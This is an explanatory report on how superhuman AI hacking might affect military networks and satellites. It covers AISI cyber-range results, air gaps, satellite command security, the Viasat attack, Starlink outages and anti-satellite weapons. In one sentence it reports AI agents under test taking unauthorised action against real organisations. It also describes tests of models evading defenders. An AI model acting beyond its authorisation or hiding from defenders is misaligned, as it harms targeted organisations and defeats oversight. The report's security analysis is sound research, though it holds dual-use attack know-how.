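| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, averaging 22 steps; a newer version finished 6 of 10 |
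| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, with 7 steps | The newer Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route in | GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12; GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy cyber range, with help from a security company and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The model was told only to recover the password data of the research network's administrator. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It formed hypotheses about the protected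 services, tested them and built its own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on earlier ranges.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to take full control of the system.

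Outside testers found a similar improvement but a clearer limit. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, it found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. But Astra solved none of the hardest challenges and did not break into any fully hardened target. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also left the 15 hardest unsolved. Hardened systems therefore vary widely in difficulty, and those that matter most to an army are probably among the hardest to break into.

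### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for an intruder and responding. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main defences because it did not work well in the simulation, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off too. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying the models therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details.

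Other differences probably made the test harder than real life. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that Zero Energy may be more secure than many companies' networks. A larger budget or a human adviser would also improve a model's chances, and AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The danger extends beyond simulations, because several times in 2026, including once at AISI, AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real organisations.

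The missing defenders matter especially for spying. An attacker who wants to wreck a network needs to stay hidden only until the damage is done, but a spy may want to read messages for years, and a victim who notices can change the keys. The best evidence on this comes from Irregular's evasion tests, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. The newer model was about as good at staying hidden as the older one, despite being much better at breaking in.

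### Classified military networks

AISI's models began with a connection to the target network. Armed forces try to deny attackers that connection by keeping their most secret networks physically separate from the internet, which is called an air gap. Such isolation has failed before. In 2008 malicious software reached US classified networks, apparently from a USB stick plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the Pentagon needed about 14 months to clean it up. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, also got into an isolated plant. In both cases somebody carried the software in, and greater intelligence alone would not let an AI do that.

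Getting secrets out is another problem. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made an infected computer vary the speed of its cooling fan so that a phone in the same room could pick up data from the sound, at up to 900 bits an hour. At that speed, sending a 256-bit key would take 17 minutes, but a one-megabyte photograph would take about a year. An AI could choose what was worth sending and compress it well, but someone would still need to get the phone into the room.

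Custom hardware and unknown configurations are different, because intelligence helps a great deal once an attacker has something to study. An AI finds flaws largely by trying ideas on a copy of the target. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra took apart a phone's software and tried its attack on its own databases before altering the target message. A military radio or command system may have no public manual and no copy for sale. Without a copy, the attacker has to experiment on the live system, where a failed attempt can set off an alarm. In wartime, armies capture each other's equipment, and an AI could probably analyse a captured radio much faster than a team of engineers could. It would still have to guess how the enemy had set up the rest of the network.

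Some human procedures are more vulnerable to an AI than others. An AI that writes convincing messages and imitates voices could trick a clerk into revealing a password or plugging in a device. It would do worse against a rule that two officers must compare a received code with one in a sealed envelope, because persuading the officers does not change the code in the envelope. To get past that rule, an attacker needs a thief or a traitor such as Walker.

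More intelligence therefore helps most after an attacker has gained access, and least with gaining it. A state that already has spies, captured equipment and access to suppliers would gain much more from a superhuman AI hacker than a state or company that has only the AI. Some of the work, such as recruiting someone with access or waiting for a maintenance visit, would take months or years however capable the AI was.

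Military systems can still be poorly protected behind their barriers. The US Government Accountability Office (2018) reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* that Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly every weapon system under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. On one system, two testers needed an hour to get in and a day to take full control. An enemy would not have had the testers' access, but the report suggests that the systems relied heavily on isolation for their security.

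### Attackers, defenders and old equipment

In cryptography, longer keys give the defender a large built-in advantage. Schneier thinks computer security is much more evenly balanced and that the balance can shift overnight. He describes AI as already superhuman at finding flaws and writing attacks, expects it to become similarly good at writing fixes, and says it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will win.

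The defender's best argument is that a program's owner can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes Aardvark, an AI tool that scans code, proposes fixes and has found new flaws in public software. If programs contain a limited number of serious flaws and defenders keep removing them, attackers should eventually find few left. Engineers can also rule out whole classes of mistake by proving that software does what its specification says. In 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA had hackers attack an unmanned helicopter running software proven in this way. The hackers started with control of one part of its computer system, but in six weeks they could not break out and disrupt the rest.

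The attacker's advantage is that one flaw may be enough. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and the defender fixes 95 of them. An attacker with an even chance of finding each of the remaining five will find at least one 97 percent of the time. Even if the defender fixes 99, the attacker will find the last one half the time. But these odds hold only if the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI, the attacker will probably miss the flaws the defender missed. This makes a lead in AI particularly valuable for hacking, since a state with a better model than its rival can find flaws the rival missed.

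Anthropic notes that AI already finds bugs faster than people can check and repair them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects "quite a painful correction" for organisations that can't use AI to defend themselves, though he thinks everyone will be better off in the end, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. This suggests that defenders may soon have very little time between the release of a fix and the first attack.

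The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, but Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government had listed as already being exploited. Old equipment takes far longer. Nearly three years after engineers fixed Heartbleed, the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable systems on the internet. The Government Accountability Office described one weapons test in which the military had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment.

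Companies can give defenders a head start by restricting their best models, as OpenAI has done with Astra's advanced hacking abilities. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability in 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months. Defenders can update a browser in that time, but a warship may spend that long at sea, and new software for its radar may need months of testing first. The NCSC advises taking old systems offline if nobody can patch them, but an armed force can't do that with a radar or command system it needs every day.

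## Hacking satellite systems

Satellites are an extreme case of old equipment that is hard to fix. But in the publicly known cyber attacks that cut off satellite services, the intruders worked through computers and modems on the ground, and the satellites themselves kept working normally.

### What an intruder could gain in each segment

Attackers usually get in through the ground segment because much of it consists of ordinary servers, office networks and remote-access software. An intruder there could steal data, shut down the service or, in the worst case, reach the computers that send commands to the satellite. Operators try to isolate those computers, but can't do so completely because commands have to reach the antennas. Journal du Net's *Cybersécurité : les inquiétantes vulnérabilités du secteur spatial français* (2026) reports that 170 French space companies got an average security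 score of 705 out of 1,000, slightly below the 725 for companies in general. Antoine Hautin, vice-president of a group behind the survey, mostly blamed the start-ups. He considers the remote takeover of a satellite unlikely today, but thinks intruders could use the flaws the survey found to get into ground systems.

On the link segment, sending a false command is much harder than eavesdropping, because the attacker needs a transmitter that the satellite can hear, the right command format and a way past the authentication. (Jamming also attacks the link, but it only drowns out the signal.)

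Someone who controlled the spacecraft itself could switch off its transmitter, turn its solar panels away from the sun or waste its fuel. Onboard protection varies widely. CYSAT, which organises conferences on space security, reports that a flaw in one satellite radio puts 28 missions at risk. It also reports that the check on new software for one maker's reaction wheels, which spin to turn a satellite, was not a digital signature. A check that uses no secret key can catch accidental errors, but an attacker can compute the right value for hostile software.

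User terminals are the easiest part to study, since anyone can buy one and take it apart. In 2022 Lennert Wouters, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, took over the software of his own Starlink dish with a circuit board that cost about $25 to make. The attack required physical access to the dish and did not affect other customers' dishes. The danger is much greater if an intruder can reach every terminal through the operator's management system.

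### How a satellite checks a command

The short code that authenticates a command would not alone stop an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again later. The control centre therefore gives each command a higher number than the last and includes that number when it computes the code. The satellite carries out a command only if the code is right and the number is higher than the last one it accepted. Guessing a 128-bit code is as hopeless as guessing a 128-bit AES key, and the attacker would also have to transmit every guess.

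These codes usually rely on symmetric encryption, so an AI that broke public-key encryption could not forge them directly. But control centres use digital signatures to check the software they get from suppliers. If an attacker forged a supplier's signature, the centre might install hostile software, which could then issue commands with valid codes. Some satellites also use signatures to check their own updates, so a forged signature could let an attacker install software directly on the satellite.

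A thief with a stolen operator key and a suitable transmitter could send commands that the satellite could not distinguish from real ones. The number of satellites at risk would depend on how the operator manages its keys. In Computer Weekly's *As space gets crowded, cyber threats from jamming to stalker satellites loom*, Patrick Trinkler says of fleets that share a key, "If you lose one key, you lose all satellites." His company, CYSEC, sells software that gives each satellite its own key. Separate keys help if a thief gets one of them, but much less if the thief gets into the system that stores them all.

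The closest publicly known case to a hostile takeover of a satellite involved two American Earth-observation satellites, Landsat 7 and Terra. In 2011 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that someone had interfered with them several times in 2007 and 2008. With Terra, the intruder completed every step needed to command the satellite but sent no commands. The commission did not prove who was responsible.

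### The attack on Viasat

KA-SAT is a geostationary satellite that provides internet access across Europe. Ukraine's armed forces were among the customers when someone attacked the network early on 24 February 2022, as Russia was about to invade. The American company Viasat, which owned the network, published an account of the attack a month later:

1. The intruder got in through a badly configured virtual private network (VPN), which let staff connect from elsewhere.
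2. From there the intruder moved to the part of the network that staff used to manage customers' modems.
3. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, several modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for others to stay connected.
4. The intruder then sent genuine management commands to a large number of home modems at once. These overwrote data in the modems' memory, and the modems could no longer connect.

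The security company SentinelOne later identified a program built to wipe modems, and Viasat said this was consistent with its own findings. The attack disrupted more than 40,000 terminals, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025). Viasat found no sign of damage to the satellite. Several governments blamed Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Securing the Final Frontier* (2025).

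In Germany and neighbouring countries, the wind-turbine maker Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 turbines. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the turbines kept running, so the main effect was that engineers could no longer monitor or control them remotely. Nothing suggests that the attacker was targeting wind power, and the turbines were affected because they used the same kind of modem.

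Viasat stabilised the network within days, but repairing the modems took longer. The company fixed some with over-the-air updates and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors by the end of March. It said the wiped modems were not permanently damaged and could be restored with a factory reset. But customers who had lost a modem still needed a working one delivered, which in Ukraine had to be done during the war.

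The effect on the Ukrainian army is disputed. *Hacking the Cosmos*, a report from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, says the attack kept Ukraine's forces from using satellite communications to respond to the invasion. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, spoke in March 2022 of "a really huge loss in communications". That September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him, and that the army relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite as a backup. These accounts are compatible, since the attack may well have removed the backup, which would have mattered much more if Russia had also cut the landlines. But Zhora also had reasons to play down a wartime weakness, and Ukraine has published too little for outsiders to settle the question.

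### Counting attacks on the space sector

Clémence Poirier, a researcher at an ETH Zurich centre, counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector in 2025 by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other public sources (*Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, 2026). None of them reached a satellite in orbit, according to Maldonado (*407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*, 2026).

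The attacks in this total vary widely in seriousness. An earlier ETH Zurich study counted 237 operations during the war in Gaza, and The Jerusalem Post reports that 71 percent were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or server with traffic until it stops responding. Another 3 percent were intrusions. If the 2025 operations had a similar mix, only about a dozen of the 407 would have been intrusions.

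Public sources over-represent attackers who want attention, and these attackers sometimes lie about who they are. In 2023, hackers who disrupted the Russian satellite operator Dozor-Teleport claimed to belong to the Wagner mercenary group. Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, a hacker group, did not admit to the attack until two years later.

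A spy agency that broke into a satellite's control system would have good reason to keep it secret, and its victim might too. Infosecurity Magazine notes that operators often record incidents as technical anomalies and that governments classify those involving military systems. In *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (Bernstein, 2026), Poirier warns that attacks aboard a satellite may also go unnoticed. The absence of satellites from the 407 is therefore good evidence about activists and criminals but weak evidence about the most capable states.

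The "400% surge" in that headline is also hard to reconcile with the published counts. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) counted at least 25 related operations against the space sector by 30 April. The much shorter war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 had produced more than 67. The 25 are probably an undercount, and companies may have seen many more attempts than became public. Kratos' *Threat briefing year in review 2026 space threat assessment* (2026) describes more than 60 active hacker groups but says that the early retaliation consisted mostly of denial-of-service attacks and defaced websites. There was no sign that anyone had hit a satellite.

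### Weak software and unencrypted signals

Academic studies suggest that the lack of known attacks on spacecraft is due more to difficult access than to good software. In *Space Odyssey*, Johannes Willbold and colleagues (2023) analysed the onboard software of three satellites: a student satellite from Estonia, a European Space Agency (ESA) test satellite and a research satellite from the University of Stuttgart. They found serious flaws in all three, and often no proper check on who was sending commands. These were small research satellites, so the results are weak evidence about a billion-dollar military satellite, but they show that some engineers relied on outsiders not knowing how their spacecraft worked.

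ESA has also let hackers attack a real satellite. In 2023 it invited teams to try to break into the same test satellite while its engineers kept overall control. A team from the defence company Thales started with ordinary user access, exploited several flaws and altered the images the satellite sent to Earth.

An eavesdropper can read some satellite traffic without breaking any encryption. In *Don't Look Up*, Wenyi Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed a dish on a San Diego roof at 39 geostationary satellites, using about $800 of ordinary equipment. Half of the links they examined carried unencrypted internet traffic. They picked up mobile phone calls, text messages, airline passengers' browsing, and Mexican security forces' communications. Satellite television companies have encrypted their broadcasts for decades to protect their income, but many companies apparently assumed nobody would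 listen to their internal links. T-Mobile and some other companies began encrypting their links after the researchers alerted them.

Superhuman codebreaking would give an eavesdropper nothing extra from these links because they are unencrypted. An AI could help sort through the recordings, but operators can cheaply protect the links with existing encryption.

### Common-mode failure in large constellations

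Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites, so an enemy attacking them one at a time would run out of missiles long before destroying the network. The network's weakness is the software and controllers that the satellites share.

Suppose 11,000 satellites each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing. About 1,100 will fail, and the chance of losing as many as 1,500 is negligible. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker finds a single flaw that disables every satellite. The average loss is still 1,100, but the operator now loses either nothing or the whole network. Adding another thousand satellites would not reduce that risk, but a second, separately written version of the software might.

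Starlink went down around the world on 24 July 2025 after a fault in the software that ran its core network, which showed that a large constellation can fail all at once. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 22:41 that it was down "along the entire front" and later that the problem was over by 01:05, according to Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene*. He called for more varied means of communication. A fault in the ground systems of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, similarly interrupted its service for about six days in July 2019, although the satellites were healthy. Many users barely noticed because their receivers could also use GPS.

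A network's controller can also cut off selected users. On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that Starshield, the military version of Starlink, had stopped working on fast-moving drones. The next day it worked again, but only at speeds up to 160 km/h. This made it harder to intercept Russian drones and forced the army to cancel some operations, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). In tv3.lt's *Tai prilygsta branduoliniam smūgiui*, an officer in charge of medium-range attack drones said that all of his unit's operations had stopped. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry measured a stable connection at more than 400 km/h.

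Who ordered the restriction remains unclear. Banco and Slattery (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had ordered it personally (*What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*). The White House had called it a "technical malfunction" (h.ua, *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, 2026). Musk later said that Ukraine had broken the terms of service and that a "loophole" had been closed. In November Ukraine reported the same problem again. SpaceX denied changing anything, and the cause was unknown (24hod.sk, *Výpadky Muskovej satelitnej siete komplikujú zostreľovanie ruských dronov, SpaceX obmedzenia popiera*, 2026). Late that month, members of Congress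 were still pressing Musk on who ordered the restriction (IBTimes UK, *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown*, 2026).

None of the parties blamed hackers. But an intruder with the same access to the network's controls might have been able to impose the same limit, and drone pilots would probably have noticed little difference in the first days.

Russian forces had lost Starlink the previous February, when SpaceX blocked terminals that were not on an approved list. One Ukrainian officer said the Russians in his area were "cut off completely". Others said Russian attacks had slowed but not stopped, and a commander expected the pressure to ease for only a few weeks, according to Dagens' *Starlink Blackout Throws Russian Units Into Chaos Across the Front*.

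### From hours of outage to permanent loss

Most satellites have a safe mode for emergencies. The spacecraft shuts down everything it can do without, points its solar panels at the sun and waits for instructions. This gives engineers time to find the fault and send corrected software, and it would often help against an intruder too. Past failures show how much recovery times vary:

| Event | What stopped working | How long it lasted | How it ended |
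|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, 2025 | The whole network | About two and a half hours | The company restored its software |
| Galileo, 2019 | The navigation service | About six days | Engineers repaired the ground systems |
| KA-SAT, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | Days to weeks or more | Updates and replacement modems |
| SOHO, 1998 | A solar observatory | Nearly three months | Engineers found it by radar, thawed its fuel and regained control |
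| Galaxy 15, 2010 | Control of a communications satellite | About eight months | Its battery ran down and its computer restarted |
| Hitomi, 2016 | An X-ray telescope | Permanently | It spun until it broke apart |

Only the KA-SAT failure was an attack, but the accidents suggest what hostile commands could do. Controllers lost SOHO for a time because they had sent it faulty commands. Hitomi's failure is more worrying. Its control system wrongly detected a spin, and the automatic correction set the telescope spinning. When the safe mode took over and fired the thrusters, a wrong setting that controllers had sent weeks earlier made the spin faster. An intruder who could change such settings might be able to use a satellite's own safe mode to destroy it.

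To destroy a large constellation this way, an attacker would have to get harmful commands or software to thousands of satellites before the operator noticed. Some kinds of damage also take time, such as a large change of orbit, which takes days or weeks with the weak electric thrusters on many modern satellites. An operator who regained control during that time could save most of the fleet, so the attacker would also have to keep the operator locked out.

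### What a superhuman AI would add

Satellites often use rare processors and operating systems that few hackers know. This obscurity has given operators some protection, but it is the protection most likely to disappear, because a superhuman AI could learn an unfamiliar system in hours if it had the manuals and code. Attackers may get these by theft. In December 2025 a hacker claimed to have taken more than 200 gigabytes from ESA servers, including source code and access tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Space Agency Confirms Server Breach*. ESA said that only a very small number of servers may have been affected and that they supported unclassified work.

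An AI could also attack many operators at once, with copies of it working on each network for months. It would still have to stay hidden, and GPT-6 Astra was no better at that than its predecessor in the tests described earlier. If an army can use any of five separate satellite networks, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of breaking into each, it would get into all five only about a third of the time. If the five shared a supplier whose software gave access to all of them, the chance could be close to 80 percent.

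Brief, slow radio contact limits even a highly intelligent attacker. A satellite in low orbit stays within range of a ground station for about ten minutes per pass. At 9,600 bits a second, a common speed for small research satellites, anyone can send it at most about 720 kilobytes in that time. This allows little trial and error, although the AI could practise on a copy of the software first. The defender is also slowed, and may have to wait for the next pass to undo the damage. Newer constellations pass data between satellites by laser and are in contact almost constantly, so they lack most of this protection but can recover faster.

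Researchers who defend satellites are short of realistic test systems and data, according to Falco, Fischer and Slay in *Guardians of the Galaxy*. But satellite operators can give an AI their own software and a spare satellite on the ground to test it on, which most attackers don't have. A company called Atalanta is already using an AI-assisted tool to test the resilience of Viasat's network, according to SecurityWeek's *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026).

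Satellites built only for military use, such as missile-warning satellites, should be harder to hack than commercial ones because they tend to have the same protections as other classified systems. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has a single office for protecting its systems, with more than 600 people and $250 million a year, according to CYSAT. If an intruder shut down the control stations for GPS satellites, the satellites would keep broadcasting for a while, but their accuracy would decline as their clocks drifted.

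But armed forces also rent a great deal of commercial capacity, and Ukraine's experience shows how dependent an army can become on it. An AI attack could plausibly stop several commercial networks for hours or days, because accidents and much less capable attackers have already stopped them one at a time. Disabling the military satellites as well, or destroying any large fleet, would require a degree of control over the spacecraft that no one has publicly demonstrated in a real attack.

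## Jamming, lasers, missiles and nuclear explosions in orbit

Armed forces can also attack satellites physically or jam their signals, and some of the methods are more than sixty years old. These methods require rockets, lasers or transmitters, even for a state that has a superhuman AI. A state that already has such weapons may not need the AI to disable satellites.

| Method | Reach | Does the service recover? | Can the victim tell who did it? | Who has shown it |
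|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and false signals | Usually the area around the transmitter | Yes, when the transmitter stops | Usually, by tracing the signal | Russia, Iran and many others |
| Ground lasers | Satellites in view, mainly in low orbit | After dazzling, but not after damage | Often roughly, from where the satellite was | China and Russia have the lasers, according to US intelligence |
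| Satellites that approach others | Any orbit, but slowly and one target at a time | Depends on what they do | Yes, but their purpose may be unclear | China, Russia and the United States have made close approaches |
| Missiles | Low orbit, and perhaps higher for China | No | Yes, because infrared sensors see the launch | United States, China, India, Russia |
| Nuclear explosion | Much of low orbit, and perhaps higher | Only with new satellites | Probably, by tracking the missile or satellite | United States and Soviet Union, in tests around 1962 |

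### Jamming and false signals

A jammer drowns out a signal with noise on the same frequency. GPS is easy to jam because its satellites are 20,200 km up. A jammer 20 km from a receiver is about a thousand times closer. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the noise arrives about a million times stronger than a satellite signal sent with the same power. Spoofing sends a false signal instead of noise, so the receiver calculates the wrong position or time.

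Jamming the signal from a satellite to the ground affects only receivers near the jammer. Jamming the signal from the ground to the satellite can affect everyone who uses that channel, but the jammer has to be in an area from which the satellite's antenna can receive signals.

Armed forces use jamming and spoofing far more than the other physical methods. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) says Russia, Iran and others do this "at scale", and RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026) says Starlink signals have been spoofed in Iran. According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), China's armed forces routinely practise jamming in both directions. The agency published the 2026 edition of *Challenges to Security in Space*, its public report on foreign space weapons, on 26 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could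 field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026).

Codebreaking could make spoofing more dangerous. If an AI found a way to forge the encrypted military GPS signal, an attacker could mislead weapons that ignore the civilian one, and their operators might not notice. But an attacker can jam the signal without breaking any encryption.

### Lasers and microwaves

A weak laser can dazzle a satellite's camera while the satellite passes overhead, and a stronger one can permanently damage the sensor. According to the DIA's report, as quoted in The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026), China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit. The DIA adds that China "may field" lasers or similar weapons in space by the late 2020s, along with ground-based ones that threaten higher orbits. In the 2022 edition, quoted in FedScoop's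 *China, Russia may soon field more capable counterspace weapons, DIA says* (2022), the DIA already expected stronger Chinese lasers within a few years, so these dates are best treated as rough.

Satellites in high orbits are much harder to attack with a laser because the beam spreads with distance. A 100-kilowatt infrared laser shining through a perfect one-metre mirror in clear air would produce a beam about 1.2 metres across at 500 km and nearly 90 metres across at geostationary height. The beam would be about 60 times as bright as sunlight at 500 km, but only about one percent as bright as sunlight at geostationary height. That might still dazzle a camera pointed at the laser, but it would not burn through anything. An AI could improve the laser's design, but someone would still have to build a larger mirror and supply more power.

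High-powered microwaves might disable a satellite's electronics without such precise aim. Chinese military and academic papers discuss them as a cheaper weapon than missiles against large constellations, according to Defense Daily's *Directed Energy Systems, Stealth Satellites Areas Of Concern In Chinese Roadmap*. These papers don't show that China has a working weapon. An annual assessment by CSIS, reproduced in The Republic of Agora (2025), found no public sign that any country had tested or used lasers or similar weapons against satellites in the year it covered.

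### Satellites that approach other satellites

In January 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite into a "graveyard" orbit. China presents the towing as a test of satellite servicing and debris removal, but a spacecraft that can tow a dead satellite might also be able to seize a working one. Another Chinese satellite, Shijian-17, has a robotic arm, according to GSMinfo's Russian-language report *Китай может разместить лазерное оружие в космосе к 2030 году*. The DIA reports that a Chinese satellite came within 10 km of other countries' geostationary spacecraft several times in 2023.

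Russia is developing Burevestnik, which the DIA describes as an anti-satellite weapon that is launched from a modified MiG-31 aircraft and attacks from orbit. The United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit, without saying what they are. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a military commentator who accuses Washington of exaggerating its rivals' programmes to justify its own. The DIA is part of the Pentagon and does have a stake in the matter, but observers in other countries can check some of its claims by tracking the satellites.

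These weapons take a long time to reach their targets unless they are already nearby. A satellite that drifts along geostationary orbit at one degree a day takes three months to get a quarter of the way round. In low orbit, tilting a satellite's path by 60 degrees requires a change in velocity of about 7.6 km a second, as much as its orbital speed. Few satellites carry nearly enough fuel for that.

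### Missiles and debris

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles. HuffPost Greece lists the tests, and the heights and debris counts below are approximate:

| Year | Country | Target | Height | Debris large enough to track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | United States | A research satellite | 525 km | Nearly 300 pieces |
| 2007 | China | An old weather satellite | 865 km | Over 3,000 |
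| 2008 | United States | A failed spy satellite | 250 km | Over 150 |
| 2019 | India | A satellite in low orbit | 280 km | Over 100 |
| 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408, an old Soviet satellite | 480 km | Over 1,500 |

Air resistance clears debris from the lowest orbits within months or a few years, but debris at the altitude of the 2007 test can stay in orbit for decades or longer. Secure World Foundation (2026), a research group, counts 6,904 tracked pieces of debris from all anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India, and 2,773 of those pieces are still in orbit.

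Only China is known to have tried to send such a missile much higher. In 2013 it launched an object to about 30,000 km, and the DIA thinks this was probably a missile that could destroy geostationary satellites. A missile takes about ten minutes to reach low orbit but several hours to reach geostationary height, so the operator of a geostationary satellite might have time to move the satellite.

The number of missiles an attacker needs depends mostly on how many satellites provide the service. Suppose the attacker fires two at each satellite in case one misses. Destroying five large satellites in geostationary orbit would take ten large missiles. Destroying Starlink's 11,000 satellites would take 22,000 missiles, and destroying even a tenth of them would take 2,200. One Falcon 9 rocket can launch more than 20 replacements, so the attacker would need more than 40 missiles to offset each launch.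 Debris from the first hits would also destroy some satellites, but the attacker could not control which.

Disabling a large constellation therefore requires something that affects many satellites at once, such as jamming, microwaves or a shared software flaw. The United States has the same problem with China's growing networks. TWZ's *New anti-satellite weapons now officially a top U.S. priority* (2026) reports that US Space Command wants weapons against large constellations in low orbit.

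### Starfish Prime and the suspected Russian weapon

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Counts vary, but a common one is that the test damaged at least eight of the roughly two dozen satellites in orbit or launched in the following weeks. Telstar 1, which relayed television across the Atlantic, launched the next day and failed for good within eight months.

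There is almost no air at that height to carry a blast wave. The explosion damages satellites in two other ways:

- X-rays travel in straight lines and can destroy electronics at once, but only on satellites in view of the explosion.
- Electrons from the radioactive debris get trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and form a belt around the planet. Satellites that pass through it over and over lose power as their solar panels degrade, and their electronics fail.

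A nuclear explosion in orbit would now put many more satellites at risk. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, estimates that about a third of those in low orbit would stop working "within hours to days" and the rest over the following months, according to Fakti.bg's *Intelligence services* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted in The Space Review said that a large enough explosion in the right place could make low orbit unusable for up to a year. Nobody has tested these official estimates on modern satellites. Cheap commercial satellites would probably fail first, because their makers shield them only against the mild radiation normal in low orbit, while many military ones have more protection, as RANE's *Russian nuclear capabilities in space could threaten the world's satellites* (2024) notes.

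The DIA's 2026 report states that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, whose detonation could cause the "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites". *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) adds that the agency warns a country could tailor an explosion to affect most orbits, including those of navigation satellites. But GPS satellites fly far above low orbit, so an explosion that disabled satellites in low orbit would not necessarily disable them. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) links Russia's interest to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, and to the expectation that the Pentagon would use commercial satellite constellations in a war.

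Russia denies having such a programme. It says that Cosmos 2553, which US intelligence links to the weapon, tests electronics under radiation. On 23 November 2026 German media reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that the German government would not confirm this and that the Russian embassy in Berlin called it unfounded. *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Threaten GPS* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that nobody had independently confirmed the payload or a launch date. Putting a nuclear weapon into orbit would break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which Russia has joined.

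### Attackers who use the same orbits

Debris and radiation can damage any country's satellites, including the attacker's. After Russia's test in 2021, the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules. The DIA says that if China used missiles in a war, the debris would threaten its own satellites and those of neutral countries. China's potential losses also grow every year as it adds satellites. By mid-2026 it had more than 510 surveillance and reconnaissance satellites and two communications constellations totaling 415 satellites.

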